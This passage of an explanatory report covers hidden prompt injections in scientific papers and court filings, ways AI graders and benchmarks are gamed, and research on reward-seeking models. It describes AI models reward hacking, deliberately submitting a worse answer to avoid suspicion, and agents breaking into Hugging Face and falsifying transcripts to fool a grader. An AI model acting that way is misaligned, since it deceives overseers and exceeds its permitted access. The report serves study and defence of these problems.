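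Zhao and colleagues' own detector divides a paper into short passages and compares each with a library of known injections. A language model then checks whether the passages that match most closely are live instructions or only discuss injections. In the main test, the detector caught 92.86% of the injections, including some types that were not in the library, and flagged no honest papers. It also caught all 17 real injections. Its weakness is that it relies on resemblance to known injections, so an author who knows this can write one unlike those in the library.

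Published defences that stop nearly all standard attacks have often failed once researchers designed attacks to get around them. Zhou and colleagues saw this with their own detector. They told DeepSeek-Chat to look for injections before scoring and to ignore any it found. It caught 99 out of 100, and the average score fell from 10.00 to 7.27, close to the 7.06 that the papers had received without hidden text. They then had a model write new instructions for each paper to avoid detection. The detector caught only 24 out of 100, and the average score rose to 8.11. Each of these attacks was a single attempt, without the rounds of improvement used in the earlier experiment.

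Detecting an injection did not always undo its effect. In the first test, 25 papers still scored more than 1.5 points above their original score, and 17 scored more than 1.5 points below it. Some of this is probably ordinary variation, but the model may also have lowered the scores of papers because it had found an attack in them. It would be safer to remove the injected passage and give the paper to a fresh copy of the model that has never seen the passage.

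### What an alarm is worth

Many of the papers that even a good detector flags can be honest, because most papers contain no injection. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 papers at a hypothetical conference contain injections. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 18 papers with injections and about 10 without. More than a third of the flagged papers would therefore come from authors who had done nothing wrong.

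The result depends heavily on how common injections are and on whether authors know how to avoid the detector. If only two of the 1,000 papers were doctored, the same detector would produce about 12 flags, only two of them correct. If 20 were doctored but their authors knew how to avoid the detector, so that it caught 24% as in Zhou and colleagues' second test, about five of 15 flags would be correct and 15 doctored papers would go undetected.

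False alarms are also hard to measure. A test would have to run on about 300 honest papers without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. At a conference the size of ICML in 2026, a 1% rate would mean nearly 250 wrongly flagged papers.

A conference should therefore have a person check a flagged paper before rejecting it. If the detector shows which passage it flagged, the person can usually tell within a minute whether it is an instruction or a harmless sentence in a paper about AI security. Organisers who hide their own instructions in papers to catch reviewers using AI would also have to check that the passage isn't one of theirs. This check won't catch doctored papers that the detector missed, because nobody has a reason to look at them.

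## Hidden instructions in court filings

Judges decide cases largely from documents the two sides write, so a litigant can hide instructions in a filing much as an author can in a manuscript. In 2026, courts in Connecticut and Brazil punished people for trying this, even though the hidden text had not changed any decision.

### What Elliott hid

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. He asked the Connecticut Superior Court for a default, a ruling against a defendant who has failed to take a required step such as answering the claim. The chief clerk denied it. On 24 July 2026 Elliott filed a "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default" with tiny white text under the heading and again at the end. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) explains that the text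 was an instruction to any AI model reading the motion to agree with it and treat the clerk's denial as an error. A second filing that day contained a shorter version.

Judge Walter Spader was reviewing the case on paper when he noticed odd stretches of white space in the two filings. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* credits the discovery to someone working for the court, but the lawyers Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, and Harris Beach Murtha credit the judge himself.

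On 31 July Spader warned Elliott about concealing text and ordered him to explain himself at a hearing on 4 August. According to the passages of the decision in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026), Elliott's next filing contained a hidden line of nonsense. On the morning of the hearing he hid a greeting in one filing, saying he hoped the reader couldn't see it, and in another he hid a link to a YouTube video, which the judge did not click on.

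At the hearing, Elliott said he had been auditing the court's AI systems as a "dutiful citizen". Some orders against him had contained only the word "DENIED", and he wanted to find out whether anyone was reading his filings. He said the later messages were a joke. Spader did not believe the audit story and called the hidden messages after the warning "stunning".

Elliott defended the audit again in an email to 404 Media. He argued that if the court used no AI, nobody would ever discover the instruction, and if it did use AI, the instruction would prove it. But a person had already found the text within a week without any AI. The instruction also asked for agreement, which would not have revealed AI use, because an order granting his motion would have looked the same whether he had persuaded a model or a clerk. The claim that hidden requests for praise in scientific papers were traps for reviewers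 has the same flaw.

404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling, and ChatGPT ruled against Elliott. When asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, it answered that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. This was a single attempt, and a model's account of what influenced it is weak evidence. A court would also want a tool that reports hidden text without being asked.

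### Why the judge punished an attempt that failed

Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings. Zeller reports in *First U.S. Court Sanctions a Litigant for Hiding AI Instructions* that Spader had denied the motion on its merits from a printed copy. Spader still held that "the wrong lies in the attempt", and compared the hidden text to a concealed lie that the intended victim happens never to read.

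He reasoned that a filing communicates with both the court and the opposing party, and that its integrity depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote" (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*). Elliott had sent a second message inside the filing, designed to change how someone would review or judge it.

Spader compared this to an *ex parte* communication, in which one side contacts the judge privately about the case. Courts forbid this because the other side cannot hear or answer the message. He asked readers to imagine a party arranging for an automated agent to secretly contact a juror during a trial.

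The comparison is good but not exact. A judge who receives a private letter knows about it and can show it to the other side. Hidden text can affect a judge's software without the judge knowing, so it is harder to correct. But a summarising tool, unlike a juror, does not decide the case, so a judge who reads the filing as well as the summary could still reach the correct result.

The comparison also explains why Spader objected to the concealment more than to the request. He wrote that Elliott was free to address the court's possible use of AI in plain words that everyone could see and answer. He considered the concealment itself evidence of a malicious purpose. An AI model might still follow an instruction printed in ordinary type, but Spader's main objection would not apply, and the opponent would have a chance to complain.

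No specific rule covered what Elliott did. Connecticut had adopted a rule on generative AI, Practice Book section 4-9, in June 2026, but it deals with output, requiring anyone who uses AI to prepare a filing to check the citations and evidence it produces. The rule was a response to lawyers who had cited cases that a model invented, and Spader wrote that planted input was "hardly imagined at the time".

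Spader relied instead on older duties. Everyone who files a document in Connecticut certifies that they are acting in good faith, and he found that hiding instructions was incompatible with this. He also cited the duty of candour and the court's inherent authority to protect its own proceedings. He allowed Elliott some latitude on procedure because Elliott had no legal training, but held that this did not extend to misusing the process itself. Other courts need not follow the decision, which is unpublished and comes from a trial judge, but the argument should apply in other courts too because duties of good faith and candour exist almost everywhere.

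Spader praised AI as a help to people who cannot afford a lawyer, and he used two AI tools while writing the decision. One checked his legal authorities, and the other, Google's Gemini, translated a Brazilian judgment on the same subject. That judgment quotes the hidden command it condemns, so Spader probably gave Gemini a document containing an injection, even though he did not use AI to review filings.

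The sanction was mild. Elliott can continue his case, but he has to file everything in person, on paper. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that this preserves his access to the court while preventing further injections, which it regards as an inherently digital tactic. Elliott objected that a clerk scans paper filings, so faint grey text could still end up in the electronic file. That is true, but a careful person can also see any text that a scanner can pick up from paper, so paper filing removes most of the difference between what people and software read.

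### The Brazilian labour case

The judgment that Spader had translated came from a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, on 12 May 2026. A worker was claiming about R$842,500 from an alleged employer, including severance and overtime. Sagin describes the judgment in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, written for the bar association of another state, where he chairs the AI committee. The worker's two lawyers had put a command in white text in the opening petition. It told AI systems to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge its documents, whatever other instructions they received.

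Accounts differ on whose AI the lawyers were targeting. A Tom's Hardware headline, *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*, identifies the target as the court's AI. *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (Elias, Matias Advogados, 2026) describes the command as a request for a superficial defence, addressed to any AI tool used in the case.

The wording supports the law firm's reading, because in Brazilian procedure the defendant, not the judge, contests a petition and challenges the documents attached to it. The lawyers most likely hoped that the employer's lawyer would ask a chatbot to draft the defence. Confusion about the target is understandable, because the court's AI found the text and the judge treated it as an attack on the whole justice system. Sagin thinks the text could also have spoiled a draft decision if the court's own model had followed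 it.

The court's tool, Galileu, helps judges and staff in Brazil's labour courts draft rulings. According to the AI security company JetStream, Galileu identified white text on a white background while the judge was reviewing the petition. Changing the font colour made the command readable. Sagin credits the judge with the discovery. Both accounts could be true if the tool raised the alert and the judge investigated it.

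The employer never responded to the claim, so the command had no defence to weaken. The judge upheld part of the worker's claim and fined the two lawyers 10% of its value, about R$84,250 (roughly $16,000), payable to the federal government. The maximum fine was 20%. He also reported them to the state bar and to the regional labour court's inspectorate.

The judge had to justify fining the lawyers, because Brazil's code of civil procedure generally exempts lawyers from this kind of fine and leaves their discipline to the bar. He reasoned that the exemption protects lawyers' independence when they represent clients, and that a lawyer who sabotages the judicial system is no longer representing a client. Sagin considers this argument sound, but it adds an exception to the rule, and a higher court might prefer to leave punishment to the bar. The judge did not hold the worker responsible, because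 clients do not draft petitions and lack the technical knowledge.

Like Spader, the judge held that the offence did not depend on the result. It was complete once the lawyers had filed the document.

### Whether punishment deters

To punish an attempt to sway a model with hidden instructions, a court needs only the file and evidence of who wrote it. If it punished only hidden instructions that worked, it would punish almost nobody, because it would have to show that a model had read and followed them and that this had changed the outcome. An opposing lawyer might not want to admit having used a chatbot, and a judge who was misled would probably never know.

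Whether a fine deters hidden instructions depends on its size and the chance of being caught. Suppose the two Brazilian lawyers stood to receive 30% of whatever their client won, and the hidden command could have raised the expected award by 5% of the amount claimed. Their expected gain would have been 1.5% of the claim, compared with a fine of 10%. The fine alone would outweigh the gain if they thought the chance of being caught was above about 15%. The threat of losing a licence would lower that figure considerably. That threat would not deter Elliott, who has no licence, and filing on paper is only slower and less convenient for him.

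Brazilian courts and bar associations acted on several more cases in the following months:

- In June, a judge in the state of Paraíba imposed fines totalling R$32,800 on a lawyer, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026).
- The bar association of Rondônia provisionally suspended a lawyer under investigation before it had formally received the court's report, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026).
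- Galileu caught another hidden command in Bahia, and the regional labour court fined the lawyer, according to OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026).
- In September, two Supreme Court justices voted to fine a lawyer in that court's first such case. The lawyer admitted hiding the text and blamed "anguish", as Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, reported.

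On 1 October, Maia (2026) reported in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* that a lawyer was fined only R$5,000 for using prompt injection. The lawyer was defending someone accused over the attack on Brazil's government buildings on 8 January 2023.

These cases do not show that deterrence has failed. Some of the lawyers may have filed their documents before hearing of the Parauapebas fine, and courts that had heard of it were more likely to look for hidden instructions. In May, *Indicação nº 61/2026* (2026) from the IAB, a national lawyers' institute, already described hidden commands as increasingly common. Nobody knows how many lawyers considered hiding instructions and decided against it.

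### Advantages that courts have over other reviewers

A court knows who is responsible for a filing. The Brazilian judge could fine the two lawyers because they had signed the petition and they alone were responsible for drafting it. A company's folder of evidence, by contrast, may have passed through a dozen employees and a software vendor, any of whom could plausibly blame another. A hospital choosing a supplier could copy part of the court's approach by requiring a named director to sign for the whole folder and adding a contractual penalty for hidden text, whether or not the text influences the review.

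The hospital would find it harder to copy the role of the opposing side in a lawsuit, which receives the same file and has a strong reason to expose anything improper in it. Elliott's instruction was also a threat to the defendant's lawyers if they used AI to summarise his motions. Sagin recommends selecting all the text in a PDF and pasting it into a plain text editor, which takes a few seconds and makes white or tiny words visible. The court filings in Elliott's case were also public, and 404 Media downloaded them and found the hidden text itself.

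An opponent helps only if they look, however, and in Parauapebas the opponent did not take part at all.

Courts can also fine people, restrict how they file and refer them to a professional body. A scientific conference can reject a paper and ban its authors, but a hospital that finds a hidden instruction can do little more than stop dealing with the party that supplied it, unless its contract provides for a penalty.

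A court also keeps the file as it received it, much as Bicakci's sealed hardware would prove which application a model had read. Brazil's national archive of case documents held the plain text of about 3.6 billion documents in 2023, according to Sagin, who warns lawyers that a later audit could easily find hidden commands there. That is true of commands with predictable wording, but an audit could miss an unusual phrase, as could the searches of scientific papers.

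### Limits of the court cases

Elliott and the Brazilian lawyers both used white text on a white page, the simplest method of concealment. Elliott also repeated his instruction so often that it left visible gaps. Sagin lists several less obvious places to hide text, including a document's metadata and the layer beneath an image. Text hidden there would leave no gap on a printed page, so Spader's attention to white space would not have helped him find it.

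The two cases also do not measure how well an AI reviewer resists manipulation. No model reviewed Elliott's motion for the court, and the employer in Parauapebas filed no defence. Galileu's two reported catches are encouraging, but calculating a detection rate would also require knowing how many hidden commands it missed. Sagin says that most Brazilian court systems rely on human review of AI output, and that the public documentation describes no general filter for hidden text.

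Human review is a weaker safeguard when a hidden instruction tells the AI to leave something out. A judge would probably question a draft that granted every request without giving reasons, but a summary that left out the defendant's best argument would look ordinary, and the judge would have to read the original filing to notice the omission. If nobody noticed, the case would end with a normal judgment, and any count of such attempts would miss the hidden instruction.

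## Benchmark results submitted by AI developers and models

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers publish benchmark scores as evidence of how capable or safe their models are. The developer chooses which version of a model to test and which scores to publish, and the model writes the answers. A score may mislead because the developer picked the best of many results, because the model passed without doing the task, or both.

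### Picking the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, reads two unnamed models' answers and picks the better answer. Software turns the votes into a score for each model, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few developers had tested many versions privately on Arena and could choose to publish only the best score. It counted 27 private versions that Meta tested in March 2025, just before releasing its Llama 4 models, and 16 more on Arena's separate ranking for image tasks.

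Picking the best score exaggerates quality even if all the versions are equally good. Each score is based on a limited number of votes, so it contains some random error. A single score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of 27 is almost certain to be too high. If the errors follow a normal distribution, each version has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations above its true level, and the chance that at least one of 27 does so is about 46%. On average, the highest of 27 scores is about 2.0 standard deviations too high, compared with 0.56 for the highest of two, 1.5 for the highest of ten and 2.2 for the highest of 50, so most of the exaggeration comes from the first few versions.

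Two standard deviations is more points when scores are noisier. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice, without telling Arena, and got scores of 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between the two copies. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, one standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high.

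LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* attributes the gap to ordinary noise because the two scores' margins of error overlap. The gap was noise, but a developer who sees both scores and publishes the higher one benefits from it. LMArena put the effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. That implies a standard deviation of about 5 points at that number of votes, and a gain of about 10 points from publishing the best of 27 scores.

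The two sides' figures for identical versions are therefore close. The paper's larger numbers come from a simulation and conflict with each other, since it gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily, which is a fair criticism of any figure from the simulation.

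Developers don't normally enter identical versions, however. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions. LMArena argues that it is good for a developer to find its best model this way, which is true as long as customers get the version that wins votes.

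The Llama 4 model that Meta entered on LMArena was a customised version tuned to appeal to voters, and LMArena had to add the downloadable version separately. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

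Arena's rules now address part of this. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers can still test several versions privately, and Arena shares the results only with them. If Arena later lists one of these models, it marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. The new votes reduce the error from picking the best score, and halve it once there are as many new votes as old ones. A developer who wants a score listed before the public release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if this is false.

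Under these rules, readers cannot tell how many versions the developer tried. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to set a public limit on versions, such as three at a time. Publishing every score would help more than the limit, because readers who know that a score is the best of 27 can subtract two standard deviations from it. If they see only that score, they have no reason to suspect that there were others, whereas a supplier's missing incident reports leave gaps in the serial numbers.

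Singh and several co-authors work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and had complained that Arena showed its model too rarely. LMArena denies favouring anyone and says any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, under a policy that has been public since March 2024.

Private testing also gives developers examples of what voters ask. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, training a model largely on Arena data raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of 500 similar requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The training helped little on other tasks. LMArena replied that the Arena-Hard result proves nothing about Arena, because Arena-Hard uses an AI grader instead of human voters.

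### Answers that fool an AI grader

An AI grader is a model that scores another model's answers. It is much cheaper than human voters, but in 2024 a program could get top marks from one without answering anything. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted a program that gave the same fixed reply to every request. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular benchmark, it won 86.5% of its comparisons after an adjustment for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model.

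The useless reply imitated the layout of the form that the grader reads, so the grader, a 2023 version of GPT-4, treated part of the reply as the answers it was supposed to compare. The layout mattered a great deal to this prompt injection, because replies that simply praised themselves won less than 1% of the time. Keeping the test questions secret would not have helped, since the researchers had refined the reply on a different, public set of questions. A person would have spotted the trick immediately.

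*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI grader that accepted responses containing no solution. The grader was being used to train another model. It was given the correct answer and only had to judge whether the model's answer matched. Partway through training, the model stopped solving problems and instead wrote a few words of the kind that introduce a solution, which the grader marked as correct.

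The researchers then gave ten trivial answers, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and stock opening phrases, to a range of graders on five sets of questions. They also measured how well the graders agreed with people on ordinary answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Grader | Trivial answers marked correct, on average | Worst case | Agreement with people on ordinary answers |
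|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Master-RM-7B (repaired) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

As a grader, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted two thirds of the trivial answers. A developer who checks a grader only on ordinary answers would not notice this, because models rarely give answers such as a lone colon unless they are rewarded for finding whatever the grader accepts.

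To repair the fault, Zhao and colleagues generated 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as wrong. They then trained new graders on these and 160,000 existing examples. The error rate fell almost to zero, even though the training examples included none of the ten test answers. The smaller repaired grader still agreed well with people.

Simpler remedies were less reliable. Having Qwen2.5-72B reason before answering, and taking the majority verdict from five attempts, cut its average error from 51% to 5% on one set of questions but raised it from 88% to 96% on another. Hiding the question, so that the same grader saw only the two answers to compare, nearly eliminated its errors in mathematics. On general questions, this cut the average error from 51% to 5% on one set but only from 62% to 50% on another, and a grader often needs the question to judge a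 general answer.

Answers other than those ten can also fool a grader. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) used an automatic search to find sets of short strings that fooled six open models more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 tests.

Newer graders do better, but a grader's error rate alone does not predict which of its faults a model will learn to exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that a trick can spread in training only if the model sometimes produces it and the grader sometimes accepts it. They call the product of these two rates exposure. For example, if a trick makes up 2% of a model's answers and the grader accepts it 60% of the time, about three of the 256 answers in each training step earn a reward for it.

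A small model learned to exploit its grader in 12 of 36 training runs, which used seven graders in total. The trick with the highest exposure took hold first in all 12, while the trick that the grader accepted most often came first in only six. Tricks took hold only on hard problems, where honest attempts usually fail. On these problems, a trick may be the only one of the model's eight answers to earn a reward, and the training method then reinforces it strongly.

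A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers again gave little protection against exploitation. Of two related graders, the more accurate one was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, and the less accurate one in only one of three. However, Lyu and colleagues had planted the tricks beforehand in the model being graded. Without planting, the model almost never produced them and did not exploit any grader within 300 steps. The specialised grader xVerify accepted each of the 14 tricks on at most 0.4% of problems, and a recent general model accepted essentially only one of the tricks.

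### Passing a task without doing it

Many benchmarks now test agents, which carry out computer tasks such as fixing a program or booking something on a website. Ordinary software usually grades the result, but models can earn points without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a tool that uses a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, look for eight kinds of flaw and write a program that scores as highly as possible without attempting the tasks. The program has to go through the benchmark's official procedure and may use only information and actions available to a model during the test. BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks and reported 219 flaws.

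In the benchmarks with the most damaging flaws, the agent can either interfere with the checking software, because both run in the same environment, or alter a report that the software trusts. Peregrine's auditors made a similar mistake when they took the bank's address from Peregrine.

Repairs helped only where the basic design was sound. After one round, almost none of the original exploits worked, but BenchJack then found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds, that share was below 10% on all four and zero on WebArena and OSWorld, which test agents on websites and desktop software. Wang and colleagues conclude that a benchmark needs redesigning if the agent and the checker run in the same process.

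BenchJack could read the benchmark's code and was looking for exploits, so its results show what is possible, not how many published scores are false. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a more realistic test of three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 1,860 tasks. The models could not see the checker's code, but they were told to find shortcuts. They passed 409 of the tasks, or 22%, without solving them. An AI grader distinguished shortcuts from real solutions, and when the researchers checked the first 49 of the 409 by hand, they found no real solutions mislabeled as shortcuts.

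Some models take shortcuts without any such instruction. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software faults. The model copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the official fixes in the projects' histories. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for any public model in that test set-up.

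The developer of IQuest-Coder-V1 may have published its score honestly, without knowing where the answers came from. Finding out requires reading how the model got its result. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) proposes reviewing recorded runs that passed to check whether each contains a real solution, and calls those that don't "unearned passes". The benchmark's maintainers then close the gap that allowed them and check new attempts the same way.

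The same paper describes an alternative, ImpossibleBench, in which the written instructions contradict the tests. No honest solution can pass, so every pass is a sign of cheating. The pass rate clearly measures how readily a model cheats, but it can't be used to correct an existing score for cheating. A reviewer needs the transcripts to do that, and an agent with enough access may be able to falsify those too.

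### Training that favours the grader

A model that looks honest in a test may be honest, or it may have learned that graders reward honesty. The two are hard to tell apart because developers normally reward the behavior they want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

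They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. The early version broke it 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The researchers saw the same pattern in a second test, about falsifying reports.

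Later versions may be better at absorbing documents, but this is unlikely to explain most of the result. The evidence comes from an earlier part of the study, which used harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, and varied whose wishes were in conflict. Over the course of training, the models' choices moved towards the grader's supposed preference when it conflicted with the wishes of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The effect of the documents changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of the others, such as users and leadership.

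The method also gave sensible results on models whose training was known. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that cheated on programming tests by editing them. On one style question, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's choices by 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86. The difference was much smaller for Kimi K2.5, with a shift of 2 points for the original and 15 for a cheating version.

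The o3 results come from a single training run and short programming tasks, and they provide little evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a finding of no effect in another model would be hard to interpret.

Even so, the late version's two figures should worry anyone who relies on honesty scores. A tester who made it obvious that they were grading honesty would probably measure a rate of broken promises near 9% and report that the model is trustworthy, even though the same model broke its promise almost ten times as often under a different belief about the grader.

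### When the party under review recognises the test

According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official laboratory tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and reduced them in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

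More laboratory tests would not have exposed this. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit, although it had passed in the laboratory. After the researchers published their results in May 2014, the company blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a repair that did not solve the problem. It admitted to using the software in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

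There is growing evidence that AI models also notice when somebody is measuring them. Højmark and colleagues collected examples from 2026 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models:

- Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes. These were cases in which neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.
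- In Claude Fable 5, internal activity differed between tasks that were easy to cheat on and tasks that were not. When Anthropic suppressed the activity associated with graders, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward.
- A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers in a test. It then handed in a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

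The last example is the most like the Volkswagen case, because the model altered its result to pass an inspection. The 5% figure is much weaker evidence, because it covers training rather than safety tests, and a model that notices a grader may behave as it would have anyway. The Fable 5 result is more informative because it shows that this awareness affected behaviour.

Models can also recognise the tests that researchers design to catch this. When Højmark and colleagues told GPT-5.5 that a grader and its users wanted different things, the model identified the conflict as a test in its reasoning and wrote the code it was told users preferred. This example was hand-picked, but it illustrates why the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead.

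Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to deceive regulators, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI intending it, because training can reward whatever scores well. Investigators at Volkswagen could look for the people who ordered the deception and the code that carried it out. In a model, there may be no such instruction to find, only patterns of internal activity that researchers are still learning to interpret. A regulator could therefore be right that no engineer intended to deceive it and still have a misleading score.

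This difference narrows once the developer knows that its model recognised a safety test. If it then publishes the score without saying so, it has chosen to mislead its readers, even though it did not design the behaviour. Anthropic's disclosures are therefore to its credit, and they give a reviewer more information than the scores alone would.

A model is also harder to test in real use than a car is on the road. The researchers in West Virginia could measure the same gases on a motorway as in a laboratory, and they could test the cars without Volkswagen's help because the cars were on sale. No instrument measures a model's honesty in real use, so somebody has to read the conversations and judge them, and the model may learn to recognise that monitoring as well. Most records of how people use a commercial model are on the developer's own computers, and an outside reviewer usually sees only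 what the developer hands over.

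## Agent transcripts in the OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers read the agents' *transcripts*, which record each agent's reasoning, actions and tool results in sequence. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked under contract to METR. Some of the agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. OpenAI chose which transcripts the researchers received, and an OpenAI model did most of the reading.

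### The attack on Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the attack to ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests hacking. Each task names a program and a security flaw in it. The agent has to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a piece of data called a flag, which it submits as proof. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the named flaw.

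On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It meant to isolate them from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal package store, and some discovered they could leave messages there. The main message board began late on 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked the others for ideas. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

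On 10 July one of the agents found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon agents were running their own code on the company's servers. About 700 took part before Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Around 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and counted more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED. Days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible.

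The agents mainly sought information about how OpenAI would score them. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scoring software, though the researchers had no time to check the labels in detail. Common Dreams reported that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, wrote that the incident "happened because the model wanted to do well on an exam".

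### A grader that did not exist

Within hours of the board's first message, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags. They could then produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks by submitting it.

The agents did not, because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that an AI grader would read their transcripts. They expected the grader to fail any agent that had not obtained its flag through the named flaw, but OpenAI ran no such grader.

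The agents put a lot of work into deceiving it anyway. They assumed it would look for the first place a flag appeared in a transcript, so they believed an agent that had already seen its flag was "poisoned" and could not pass, even with a convincing break-in later. Some warned newcomers not to look at their flags. One poisoned agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others, more than 15% of them about falsifying transcripts. Other groups tried to replace the target programs with easier ones or to interfere with the scoring. Agents with little computing budget left sometimes gave up their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn something about the scoring.

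At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the researchers read expressed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. Looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated grader, not people.

Højmark and colleagues had shown that a model's beliefs about its grader can change how often it breaks a promise. In the ExploitGym runs, a false belief about a grader was enough to start a large effort to falsify evidence. Telling a capable agent that somebody will read its transcript may therefore make the transcript less reliable, at least when the agent can't complete its task honestly.

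The agents did not try to disguise their written reasoning, even though a grader with the whole transcript could also have read it. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents planning to do so and found none. They aren't sure why, but one possibility they raise is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning, so the models may have learned that graders ignore it. This helped the investigation, because agents often described a falsification plainly right next to the false result.

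### False results in the transcripts

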